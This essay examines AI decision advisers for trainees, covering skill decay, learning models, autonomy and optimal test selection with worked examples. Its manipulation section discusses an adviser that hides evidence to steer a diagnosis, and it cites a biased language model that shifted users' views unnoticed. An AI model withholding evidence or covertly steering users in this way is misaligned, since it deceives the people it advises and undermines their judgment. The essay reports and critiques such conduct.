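# AI Advisers That Teach: Helping People Learn to Decide While Leaving the Decision to Them

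## Advising someone who is still learning to decide

An AI adviser is a system that gives information, recommendations or coaching to a person, who then makes the decision. Doctors and judges already work with such systems, and many users are still learning their trade. Each piece of advice therefore affects both the case at hand and how well the person will handle later cases. Research on advisers that teach covers both effects and draws on educational psychology, economics and machine learning.

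*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who must judge whether a patient has a bacterial infection but can order only a few tests, since tests take time and money. Software built from a very large number of past cases picks the tests, because it estimates more accurately than the doctor how strongly each result points to infection. The doctor then interprets the results using their own beliefs, which may be wrong, and makes the diagnosis. Suppose this doctor is a first-year trainee. If this were the trainee's only patient, the best advice would be whatever led to the best diagnosis today. But the trainee will see hundreds more patients, so what they learn from this case matters too.

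### Why the person keeps the decision

Noti and colleagues argue against letting the software make the diagnosis instead, because regulations and ethical principles require a human to remain accountable for consequential choices. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) notes that clinical AI systems increasingly match or exceed clinicians on some diagnostic benchmarks, which makes this option more tempting each year.

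Other reasons concern the software's limits. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, point out that AI learns from existing data and will have difficulty with a new virus, a rare injury or a patient whose body or circumstances are unusual. The system may also be biased, offline or wrong, and then someone has to notice and take over.

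This last reason assumes that the doctor is competent without the software, because otherwise they can't catch its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for ultrasound specialists, warns that trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never gain the unaided skill they need to recognise its errors. So a hospital that keeps a human in charge as a safeguard may weaken that safeguard if it trains them entirely on AI advice.

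How much this matters depends on how good the software becomes. Macnamara and colleagues concede that if AI becomes nearly perfect at a task in almost all circumstances, people may not need to maintain their own skill at it. Such progress would weaken the argument from accountability less than the argument from error-catching, although a doctor who cannot judge the advice is accountable in little more than name.

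### Kinds of help

The software can inform the trainee by pointing to a test or showing a result and leaving the trainee to interpret it. It can recommend by naming the most likely diagnosis. It can coach by giving hints, asking the trainee to try first, or commenting on the attempt afterwards. Or it can do the task and give the trainee a finished diagnosis to sign, which is delegation even though the trainee's name is on the form.

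Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes a similar range, from giving answers, through offering hints and feedback, to evaluating a person's own attempt. Fan adds that a tool's design does not determine what its user does. A student can click through hints without thinking, and a doctor who receives a complete answer may check every step of it. To know how much practice someone is getting, we need to know which parts of the work they do themselves: planning, producing an answer, monitoring, verifying, or correcting.

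Fan also distinguishes having the authority to decide from doing the thinking. Having the final say does not ensure that a trainee learns, because they may approve whatever appears on the screen. Conversely, a trainee in a strict program may have no choice of exercises but still do all of the reasoning.

The order in which the learner and the AI work also matters. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) considers trainees whose AI always produces the first differential, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. These trainees get no practice at making the list themselves, though they may become skilled at reviewing it.

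### Assisted and independent performance

Assisted performance is how well the trainee does with the software, and independent performance is how well the same trainee does after losing access to it. Hospitals and software companies can easily observe assisted performance in daily work, but measuring independent performance requires a deliberate test.

Macnamara and colleagues explain the difference with an imagined experiment in which learners are randomly assigned to train with or without a high-performing AI assistant. The assisted group should improve quickly and pull ahead, but their scores partly measure the software's performance. If the assistant is then withdrawn, as happens in real life when a system fails, they may do worse than the people who never had it.

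Suppose a trainee gets 60 percent of diagnoses right on arrival and 85 percent with the software throughout the following year. The hospital then tests the trainee alone and finds 70 percent. Fan would record a gain of ten points in unassisted capability. But if an identical trainee who spent the year without the software would have reached 78 percent, then the skilling effect, the change in independent performance that the earlier assistance caused, is minus eight points. The hospital can detect this loss only by comparing the trainee with people who trained without the software, because the trainee's own score rose over the year.

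Psychologists knew of this problem long before AI. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of research on it in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define performance as the temporary changes observable during or just after practice, and learning as relatively permanent changes that last through periods of disuse and carry over to new situations.

Learning and performance can each occur without the other. In a classic 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, rats wandered through a maze for ten days without a reward and showed little sign of learning it. When food appeared at the goal on the eleventh day, their errors soon fell to the level of rats that had received food all along. The rats had therefore been learning the maze before their performance improved.

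In another experiment from the review, people practised finding the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some did all the problems about one shape before moving to the next, while others did the shapes in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second group did better a week later. This is probably because the first group knew in advance which method to use, so they never practised choosing one. An AI adviser that names the diagnosis before a trainee has considered the patient may similarly deprive the trainee of practice at reaching a diagnosis.

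Psychologists call conditions of this kind "desirable difficulties". *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) lists several, including spacing out study sessions, testing people instead of presenting the material again, and giving feedback intermittently instead of continuously. These conditions can slow people down during practice but help them later. Most AI tools instead give fast, continuous help that makes the task feel easy. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people also tend to mistake smooth performance for learning. Learners may therefore prefer the worse method and believe that it works. Much of this evidence comes from word lists, simple movements and school problems. It gives good reason to suspect that AI advice can improve people's immediate results while leaving them less skilled later, but it cannot show how often that happens with professional judgments.

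### How much help to give

A trainee who is completely lost learns little, so an adviser should not make everything difficult. Educational researchers use the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of how much help to give, and how much to withhold, so that a student learns best. *Assistance dilemma*, a short statement of the problem from the research centre LearnLab, draws on a paper by Koedinger and Aleven about Cognitive Tutors, computer programs that coach students through problems step by step.

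LearnLab places the dilemma at the centre of an old debate about schooling. One side wants direct instruction and drill, which means more assistance, and the other wants students to discover and construct knowledge for themselves. LearnLab does not expect either side to turn out right. It proposes specifying the ways help can vary, then working out the best level for a given goal and what the student already knows. The same hint may therefore be too much help for one trainee and too little for another, or too much for the same trainee six months later.

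Human tutors constantly have to choose how much help to give. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study of young children learning to assemble a puzzle, in which children gained most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole solution and then asked the child to repeat it, an approach the study called "disastrous". But giving too little help can also fail. Fan describes a trial of AI feedback in which novices who received only prompts to reflect often could not act on them.

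*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines the dilemma in current language models. An assistant that steps in too early does the person's reasoning for them, and one that waits too long leaves them stuck, so the timing of help matters as well as the amount. The models in the study stepped in sooner than human teachers did and tended to give complete solutions.

The goal of the training matters as much as the student. Trainees who will always work with the software need to learn how to work with it, but those who must cope when it fails need to learn more than that. Macnamara and colleagues see the greater danger in training that teaches only how to work with the software.

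### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

An experienced doctor and a trainee can use the same software and suffer different harm. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) defines the terms that medical educators use. Deskilling means losing abilities one once had, never-skilling means failing to develop them, and mis-skilling means learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool. For example, if the software gives too much weight to a blood marker, the trainee may keep doing the same long after the software is gone.

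Deskilling comes from disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes how each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while together they erode the skill. Of these harms, deskilling is the easiest to detect, because the person's earlier results provide a baseline, and in principle the easiest to treat, because the person can resume practicing. Macnamara and colleagues cite research on airline pilots whose manual control was rusty but largely intact after years of using autopilot, while their ability to keep track of the plane's position and the next steps had declined markedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration now recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand.

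Never-skilling doesn't show up as a decline in performance, because the trainee never had the skill to lose. BMJ compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on, so that the learner first drives unaided when it switches off. To detect never-skilling, a hospital would need to test trainees without the software and compare them with others who had learned differently.

People cannot be relied on to notice when using AI weakens their skills or keeps them from learning new ones. Macnamara and colleagues observe that someone who has stopped operating altogether knows that their skills are out of use, but a surgeon who operates every week with AI guidance sees a run of successful operations and may conclude that nothing has changed. Learners may believe that they understand a task because they have followed good explanations of it. Macnamara and colleagues proposed all this as theory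 in 2024, when they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Experiments have since begun to test it, and the effects that Fan collects range from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial.

### Learner models, discount factors and POMDPs

To design an adviser that takes learning into account, researchers need a learner model, which is a mathematical description of how someone's skill or beliefs change with practice, feedback and help. These models can be quite simple. Noti and colleagues represent a doctor's understanding as a set of weights, one for each test. Each weight represents how strongly the doctor thinks that test bears on the diagnosis. The doctor revises a test's weight each time they use the test, and with enough use the weight approaches its true value.

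Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, use a version in which the error in the weight a doctor gives a test depends only on how often the doctor has seen that test. If each viewing halves the error, a trainee who starts by treating a test as twice as informative as it is will treat it as 1.5 times as informative after seeing it once and 1.25 times after seeing it twice. If the software never recommends a test, the trainee never corrects its weight. Guan and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI always calls for chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia, so the doctor never learns how informative a blood oxygen reading is. Because unused weights never get worse in this model, it can describe never-skilling but not deskilling.

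A learner model predicts what the trainee will know later, but the adviser also needs a rule for weighing later results against present ones. The usual rule is a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, which Noti and colleagues call the algorithm's "patience". A result one round from now counts δ times as much as a result today, a result two rounds from now counts δ² times as much, and so on. With δ = 0.9, a diagnosis ten rounds ahead has about 35 percent of the weight of today's. With δ = 0.5, it has about 0.1 percent.

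Suppose that teaching the trainee a new test adds one unit of error today and reduces error by 0.2 units in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the later reductions are worth 0.2 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds one when δ is greater than about 0.83. The adviser should teach the new test if δ is above that value and otherwise leave the trainee with the familiar one. Whoever deploys the software sets δ, so it reflects the patience of the hospital or vendor, and the trainee might choose a different value.

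Nobody can observe a trainee's skill directly. For most of their analysis, Noti and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows the doctor's starting beliefs and speed of learning. Without that assumption, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of acting over time when part of the situation, here the trainee's skill, is hidden. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The adviser sees only signs of skill, such as right and wrong answers, so it estimates the probability of each possible skill level and revises these estimates after every answer. Each action, such as giving a hint or staying silent, can change the quality of the current decision, the trainee's skill and what the adviser learns about that skill.

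A small calculation shows why the last of these matters. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a trainee can read a certain scan. A trainee who can read it is right 90 percent of the time, and one who can't is right half the time by guessing. If the trainee works alone and answers correctly, the probability that they have the skill rises to about 64 percent. If the adviser shows the answer first and both kinds of trainee copy it, a correct answer leaves the probability at 50 percent. An adviser that always helps therefore learns almost nothing about a trainee's skill from their correct answers.

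## What it means to leave the decision with the person

Suppose a doctor signs every diagnosis that software proposes but can no longer check any of them. The hospital can truthfully report that a human makes the decisions. Whether the doctor still has any autonomy depends on what we mean by the word, because it covers several things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) starts from the common philosophical view that autonomous people govern themselves. Governing oneself requires both competence, which is the capacity to make informed judgments, and authenticity, which means that the values behind those judgments are the person's own. Both can vary between fields, so a doctor may lose autonomy over diagnosis but keep it elsewhere. We can break this idea into five conditions for someone with an AI adviser. The person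 should have the final say, control when help comes, decide for reasons they understand, be free from manipulation, and keep the ability to decide alone.

### How the conditions come apart

The signing doctor's formal right to overrule an AI adviser is of little use if the doctor can't tell when to use it. According to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), people need enough time, knowledge and skill, as well as controls within reach, to intervene effectively. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, observe that many practitioners now have to supervise work they could not do themselves and are still responsible for the results.

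Outside pressure can leave even a skilled doctor with the final say in name only. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licence or face prosecution, so few would often risk disagreeing with it, even though they are free to.

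Controlling the help you get is separate from making the final decision. The doctor in the model by Noti and colleagues decides on the diagnosis but doesn't choose the tests, possibly because an insurer pays only for those that the algorithm picks. A harder case is a trainee who has complete control over when and how to get help, and asks for the answer every time. This trainee may finish the year unable to diagnose anyone. A rule that trainees must try first would take away some of that control, but they could agree to it at the outset. That would respect their choice without letting them drop the rule whenever they are tired.

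Doctors also need to know when the advice is likely to be wrong if they are to decide for reasons they understand. Radiologists learn the ways an MRI scan can fail, and pause it if the patient stops holding their breath. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems rarely give such signs, so users have only a general idea of how reliable the system is. In the studies they cite, explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong outputs or accepting right ones. A doctor can find an explanation convincing without knowing what finding should change the diagnosis.

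Buijsman and colleagues suggest warnings tied to an AI system's known weaknesses, such as an alert when a patient is unlike those in the training data. NarxCare, for example, can count painkillers that someone bought for a pet, and a supporting system could point out the vet's prescription. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well such warnings work.

Manipulation threatens authenticity, and people may not notice it. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. Participants tended to write in favour of that side and to lean the same way when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30 percent when it contradicted that view. A doctor whose software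 is biased towards aggressive treatment might also come to favour it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. They also consider changes in values harder to repair than lost skill, because the person may no longer know which values were originally theirs. However, the experiment shows a shift of opinion after one writing task, which is much less than a lasting change in a doctor's values.

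The signing doctor fails the last condition, the ability to decide alone. But lacking that ability isn't always bad. Buijsman and colleagues think that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if they now produce better programs with AI.

We also can't settle the matter by asking people how they feel. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection to others. The signing doctor may feel that all three needs are met. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (Calvo, Peters and colleagues, 2020) applies a psychological model that separates six spheres in which people experience technology, so a tool may feel liberating to use and still make someone dependent over the course of a career.

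### Why protect competence if the AI is better?

The practical argument has four premises: even a better adviser will sometimes be wrong or unavailable, a competent person would handle some of those cases, people who lean on the adviser lose their skills or never develop them, and keeping people competent prevents more harm than it causes. If all four are true, we should protect people's competence even if this makes some of today's decisions worse.

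There is some evidence that people lose skill when they rely on AI or other software. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers and their own procedures as they relied more on AI, and auditors who did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues after working mainly with support software. The first finding is self-reported, and the auditors may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) accept that handing work to AI can impair particular skills but doubt that it erodes basic cognitive abilities. Research on cognitive training has generally found that practice improves the trained task and little else, which suggests that these basic abilities are hard to change.

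The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about the drawbacks of staying in practice. Suppose the software misdiagnoses 1 patient in 200, and a doctor in good practice would catch half of its mistakes. Over 10,000 patients, a doctor who can't check the software lets through 50 errors. Suppose also that staying in practice means diagnosing 500 of those patients without the software, and that the doctor gets 10 percent of them wrong. That makes 50 errors among the practice cases and about 24 among the rest, or 74 in all, so the practice does more harm than good. But if the doctor writes down a diagnosis for those 500 patients and then consults the software before treating them, the total falls to about 25, and the only drawback is the extra time.

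How people work with the software therefore matters as much as how accurate it is. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people whole tasks instead of making them correct an AI's work. They cite a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI read the scans separately, in place of the usual two radiologists, and either could send a patient for further tests. This saved work and improved detection. Buijsman and colleagues expect the radiologists to keep their skill because they still do the entire reading, but the results they report are about screening and don't show whether skill was kept. *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), by the same three researchers, argues that the AI's role matters even when the system reports how uncertain it is.

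Another argument holds that using a skill well is part of a good life, so people lose something when software does the skilled part of their work, even if the AI makes no mistakes and every patient does better. Charles Ess, who writes in the tradition of virtue ethics, counts diagnosing an illness among the skills worth cultivating, along with playing an instrument and knitting. Practising them brings a sense of mastery and a deep contentment. Ess fears that autonomous systems will remove the opportunities to acquire such skills.

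I would not expect a patient to accept a worse diagnosis so that the doctor can flourish, so the argument can justify only so much in medicine. It is more persuasive where the person deciding also bears the consequences, as in playing chess or planning one's own life. It also doesn't establish which skills to protect, since a doctor who no longer needs to diagnose patients could flourish by learning the violin instead.

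Some people question whether individuals need to be competent at all. Bownds (2025) quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argues that human capability lies partly in the networks people form. No one person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. Doctors also depend on laboratory work they could not do themselves. In Appiah's example, however, somebody still understands each part. If every doctor relies on the same software for the same judgment, there may be nobody left who can check it.

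The most familiar objection is that people were right to let calculators take over arithmetic. The blog post *No, AI won't deskill students*, by carlolc, argues that handing a task to a machine doesn't by itself show that we have lost something we need. We still have to ask whether the skill is useful to us, and where. Many skills we will be able to let go.

Buijsman and colleagues accept that the decline of mental arithmetic is rarely a problem, but they point out that calculators are far more reliable than AI and that a calculator's serious failures are easier to spot. Children also learn arithmetic before they depend on calculators, because it gives them a general skill with numbers. Similarly, someone who has learned to code can judge and diagnose code that an AI writes. As AI becomes more reliable, its remaining mistakes won't necessarily become easier to see, and people may look for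 them less carefully.

### Simplifying or manipulating

An adviser can also influence a decision by what it leaves out. Noti and colleagues describe software that recommends a throat culture, which the doctor knows how to read, instead of a more precise blood test that the doctor would misinterpret. Similarly, many weather apps show humidity, which people generally understand, instead of the dew point, which is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

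Noti and colleagues ask whether such an adviser is simplifying the problem or manipulating the person, and concede that there is "no formal distinction" between the two. In both cases the algorithm adapts to human limitations by giving less informative advice. They suggest judging by context, and would object if the algorithm led a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that revealed less than the alternatives.

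Their model scores the adviser only on the doctor's prediction errors. If the doctor made the same predictions, an adviser that explains why it chose the throat culture would get the same score as one that hides the reason. To tell the two advisers apart, we need to know what the doctor expects and would agree to.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines withholding true evidence for fear that it will mislead. In its example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of something she sincerely and justifiably believes. She deliberately leaves out a fact that Bob would wrongly take as evidence against it, and he has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and argues that it is usually wrong, even though Anna says nothing false, because Bob hasn't agreed to let her select his evidence and she has bypassed his ability to weigh it for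 himself.

Unlike Anna, the software in Noti and colleagues' model chooses which test to run before anyone knows the result, so it can't select results that favour a particular diagnosis. A chatbot would be much more like Anna if it read the blood result, settled on a diagnosis and then left the result out of its summary. Although the software may not believe or intend anything, the people who design it to behave this way do.

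It also matters whether people expect an adviser to leave things out. Breakey notes that courts keep some evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past misconduct, but tell them that such rules exist. Similarly, a doctor who knows that the software recommends only familiar tests can look up the others. Breakey also allows that nobody has time to mention everything, but this excuse weakens over repeated conversations, since an adviser that has helped the same trainee with hundreds of patients has had time to explain the blood test.

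The practice passes Breakey's "sunlight test" if it would still work when the other person understood it and consented, and often it would. The software could tell the doctor that it recommends the throat culture because the blood test takes practice to interpret, and offer to teach the doctor how to interpret it. The advice fails the test if it works only while the doctor doesn't know about the selection.

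Other theories of manipulation lead to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes an influential view that manipulation is hidden influence. This view would count against any adviser that conceals how it selects information, but it has trouble explaining nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative but hardly hidden. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes and disputes the view that manipulation is trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. By that definition, the throat-culture software would not be manipulative, because its purpose is to make the doctor's beliefs more accurate.

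Every adviser has to leave something out, but that doesn't justify choosing what to omit in order to steer the person's decision. The encyclopedia makes a similar point with the example of a man on a crowded subway. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

### Empowerment as a measure of autonomy

To build software that protects autonomy, designers need something they can calculate, and some use a quantity called empowerment. It measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the person's actions A and later states S:

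max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. We take the maximum over all the ways of choosing among the actions.

Suppose a doctor has four treatments, each of which reliably leads to a different outcome. If the doctor is equally likely to choose each one, the four outcomes are equally likely, so H(S) is 2 bits. Knowing the treatment removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the treatments lead to one outcome and two to another, empowerment falls to 1 bit. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero, because the doctor's choice doesn't affect the outcome.

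*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of empowerment called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the person's actions and later states under the person's actual behaviour. A doctor who always picks the same treatment has an effective empowerment of zero, even though the maximum is 2 bits. The assistant learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's current action, and the gap between the two predictions shows how much the action matters. Training rewards the assistant for widening this gap, so it never has to work out what the person wants.

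The tests of this method used simulated people. In a grid where the assistant moves blocks out of a person's way, it did about as well as an earlier empowerment method with two blocks and much better with more. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored about 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for the earlier method. These results show that assistants can help without inferring goals, at least in small games, but they don't show whether anyone learns from the help.

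People don't always want more options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might work against their decision.

Empowering one person can take control away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated grids, each with an assistant, its user and a bystander. In 27 to 56 percent of grids, depending on what the assistant could do, training it to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random. When the assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued that instead, the range was 49 to 96 percent. In some grids the assistant ended up on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Rewarding the assistant for both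 people's empowerment reduced the problem but left the user worse off. A hospital would face a similar conflict if its software sent all the instructive cases to one trainee.

Even for one person, control over outcomes is different from understanding them. Suppose one doctor knows what each of the four treatments does, while another sees only four unlabelled buttons. Each button still leads reliably to a different outcome, so both doctors have a maximum empowerment of 2 bits. Effective empowerment can even be higher for the doctor who understands less. For a given patient, the first doctor always picks the right treatment and scores zero, while the second presses buttons at random and scores 2 bits.

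Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, greater effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on how well people achieve their goals on average. One is that those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, so people act differently because they want different things. But doctors treating the same patient mostly want the same thing. If training rewarded an adviser only for the doctor's effective empowerment at that one choice, teaching the second doctor what the buttons do would lower its reward.

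## Choosing what to show a learner: short-term accuracy against learning

An adviser has more reason to teach if we score it on how accurately the doctor predicts over many patients. Noti and colleagues' model lets us calculate which tests such an adviser should show a particular doctor.

### What a test is worth for one patient

In the model, the doctor predicts a number y, such as a patient's risk of infection, from the results of n tests. The true value is a weighted sum of those results:

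y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here c is the average risk, x₁ is the result of test 1, a₁ is its true weight, and so on. Each result is on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The results are independent, so a high result on one test doesn't make a high result on another more likely.

The adviser picks at most k tests for each patient. It knows the true weights, but the doctor predicts with their own weights, h₁, h₂ and so on. If the doctor doesn't see a test's result, they assume it was average, so it adds nothing to their prediction.

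We can now work out how each test affects the doctor's mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gap between prediction and truth. A hidden test with weight a changes the true risk by ax and the prediction by nothing, so the doctor misses by ax. Since x² averages 1 on this scale, that adds a² to the error. If the doctor sees the test, they count it as hx instead of ax and miss by (a − h)x, which adds (a − h)². Because the results are independent, the contributions of different tests simply add up. Showing the doctor a test therefore reduces the error by

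value = a² − (a − h)²

The first term is the test's informativeness, which is how much the error would fall if the doctor read the test perfectly. The second is the divergence, which is how much error the doctor's misreading adds back.

The value also equals h(2a − h), which is positive only if h has the same sign as a and is less than twice its size. Seeing a test result therefore still helps a doctor who gives it too little weight, but it makes the doctor's predictions worse if they give it more than twice its proper weight or interpret it in the wrong direction.

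Noti and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who has three possible tests:

| Test | True weight a | Doctor's weight h | Informativeness | Divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |

With no tests, the doctor's error is 0.14. Showing tests 2 and 3 reduces it to 0.0925, which is the best the adviser can do for a single patient. Adding test 1, the most informative of the three, raises the error to 0.2525 because the doctor overreacts to it. An adviser that ignored the doctor's beliefs would show all three tests, leaving the doctor with a larger error than if it had shown none.

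### What changes when the doctor learns

Suppose this doctor masters a test after using it once. If the adviser shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to read test 1. Over two patients, the totals are 0.2525 and 0.1825, so showing only two tests still gives less error. Over three patients, the totals are 0.2525 and 0.2725, so showing all three is better, and its advantage grows by 0.09 with each further patient. If we discount later patients by a factor δ, showing all three tests is better when δ is above 0.64.

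Noti and colleagues count only the predictions the doctor makes with the adviser present, but we can also use their example to work out independent performance. Suppose the adviser shows only tests 2 and 3 for a year, then goes offline, and the doctor orders all three. The error for the next patient rises from 0.09 to 0.25, because the doctor still gives test 1 nearly three times its proper weight. If the doctor had worked alone all year and ordered all three tests, they would have made this mistake with their first patient and learned from it. The skilling effect is therefore negative, even though every recommendation was the best one for the patient at hand, given what the doctor believed.

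Most learning is more gradual than this. To allow for it, Noti and colleagues assume that

(a − hₘ)² = φ(m) × (a − h₀)²

where h₀ is the doctor's starting weight for a test and hₘ is the weight after seeing that test m times. The function φ starts at 1 and falls towards zero as m grows. They call any learning of this kind "φ-convergent". The definition leaves open what feedback the doctor gets and how they use it. In the main example, a fraction w of the error in the weight remains after each viewing, so φ(m) = w²ᵐ. A doctor with w = 0 masters a test at once, while one with w = 0.9 corrects only a tenth of the remaining error each time.

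If the adviser shows the same test to every patient, its total discounted value is

a²/(1 − δ) − (a − h₀)²/(1 − δw²)

The test's informativeness counts in full for every patient, but its divergence counts less as the doctor learns. For an adviser with δ close to 1, the early mistakes hardly matter compared with the many better predictions that follow.

### Why the adviser can keep showing the same tests

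Noti and colleagues prove that in this model some stationary policy, which shows the learner the same tests for every patient, does at least as well as any policy that changes them. So there is never any need to start with familiar tests and bring in harder ones later, as a good teacher might.

The first step of the proof shows that the best policy must eventually settle on a fixed set of k tests. If it kept rotating among more than k tests forever, the doctor would learn to read all of them almost perfectly. The adviser would then do better by showing only the k most informative ones.

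The second step shows that the adviser should choose one test and stick with it from the start. Suppose the adviser plans to show the throat culture today and the blood test from tomorrow onwards. This can beat showing the blood test from today only if today's more accurate prediction outweighs the delay in learning. But tomorrow the adviser will face the same choice. The doctor will be no better at reading the blood test, because they won't have seen it, and will read the throat culture at least as well as before. So if waiting is worthwhile today, it will be worthwhile tomorrow and every day after that. The adviser should therefore either start showing the blood test today or never show it.

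This argument works only because the doctor learns each test separately. In real training, an easier test often prepares a student for a harder one, which is a good reason to delay the harder one. The theorem is therefore no reason for teachers to stop introducing material gradually.

It does make the adviser's calculation easy. A computer can work out the discounted value of each test, sort the tests by that value and take the top k with positive values. This takes hardly any time, even with thousands of tests.

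### Patience and speed of learning

Noti and colleagues illustrate how patience affects the choice with an example in which the adviser can show only one of two tests. Test 1 has a true weight of 1, but the doctor gives it −0.5 and so takes a high result as a sign that the patient is well. Test 2 has a true weight of 0.4, and the doctor gives it 0.75. For the first patient, test 2 is better, with an error of about 1.12 compared with 2.41 for test 1. But once the doctor has learned the true weight of the test shown, the error is 1 with test 2 and only 0.16 with test 1.

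The two tests are equally good overall when their discounted values are equal. The difference in informativeness is 1² − 0.4² = 0.84, and the difference in divergence is 1.5² − 0.35² = 2.1275. Setting the values equal gives

0.84/(1 − δ) = 2.1275/(1 − δw²)

and solving for δ gives the threshold

δ* = 1.2875/(2.1275 − 0.84w²)

An adviser should show test 1 if its patience is above a threshold, which is about 0.61 for a doctor who masters a test at once (w = 0) and about 0.89 for a slow learner (w = 0.9). The threshold is higher for the slow learner because, for the first five patients, they predict less accurately with test 1 than they would with test 2.

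We can also read δ as the probability that the doctor will see another patient with the adviser. The thresholds then correspond to an average of about 2.5 patients for the fast learner and 9 for the slow one. A trainee who is about to move to another ward might therefore never see the harder test. The calculation leaves out anything the trainee would have gained from that test on the next ward, unless whoever sets δ includes it.

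The same pattern holds for any number of tests. Noti and colleagues prove that as δ rises, the best selection never becomes less informative, and that above some value of δ it consists of the k most informative tests. Faster learning has a similar effect. The adviser also has more reason to show a difficult test to a doctor who makes most of their progress in the first few attempts.

This can disadvantage slow learners. With δ = 0.8, the adviser in the two-test example should show test 1 to anyone with w below about 0.79 and test 2 to anyone above it. The error of a doctor with w = 0.5 will fall towards 0.16, while that of a doctor with w = 0.9 will stay at about 1 for as long as they use the adviser. Each gets the selection that minimises their own discounted error, but the slower learner will permanently know less than the faster one.

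### When the adviser misjudges the doctor

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows the doctor's weights and speed of learning exactly. Noti and colleagues also calculate how much harm the adviser can do when it gets these wrong. The adviser only chooses which tests to show, so a mistake is harmless unless it changes the selection. When it does, the loss is no greater than the combined errors in the values of the tests affected. Confusing two tests of almost equal value therefore does little harm.

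In the three-test example, the adviser should hide test 1 if there is only one patient, because the doctor gives it a weight of 0.8. If the adviser estimates that weight at 0.65, it will still hide the test, as it would for any estimate above 0.6. But if it estimates 0.5, it will value the test at 0.05 instead of −0.16 and show it, raising the doctor's error from 0.0925 to 0.2525.

Misjudging how fast someone learns matters most when they have a lot to learn. Suppose δ is 0.8 in the two-test example and the adviser uses w = 0.9 for a doctor whose true value is 0.5. The adviser will choose test 2 when it should choose test 1, and the doctor's total discounted error will be about 5.2 instead of 3.6. If the doctor already interpreted both tests almost correctly, the same misjudgment would make almost no difference.

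### When tests are correlated

Medical test results are rarely independent. Someone with a high temperature is more likely to have a raised white cell count, so a doctor who sees only the temperature can guess the count. Guan and colleagues extend the model to tests like these. The doctor in the model fills in each missing result with the best guess from the results they have seen, then applies their own weights to all the results, including the guesses. A false belief about a test can therefore distort the doctor's predictions even when they never see that test's result.

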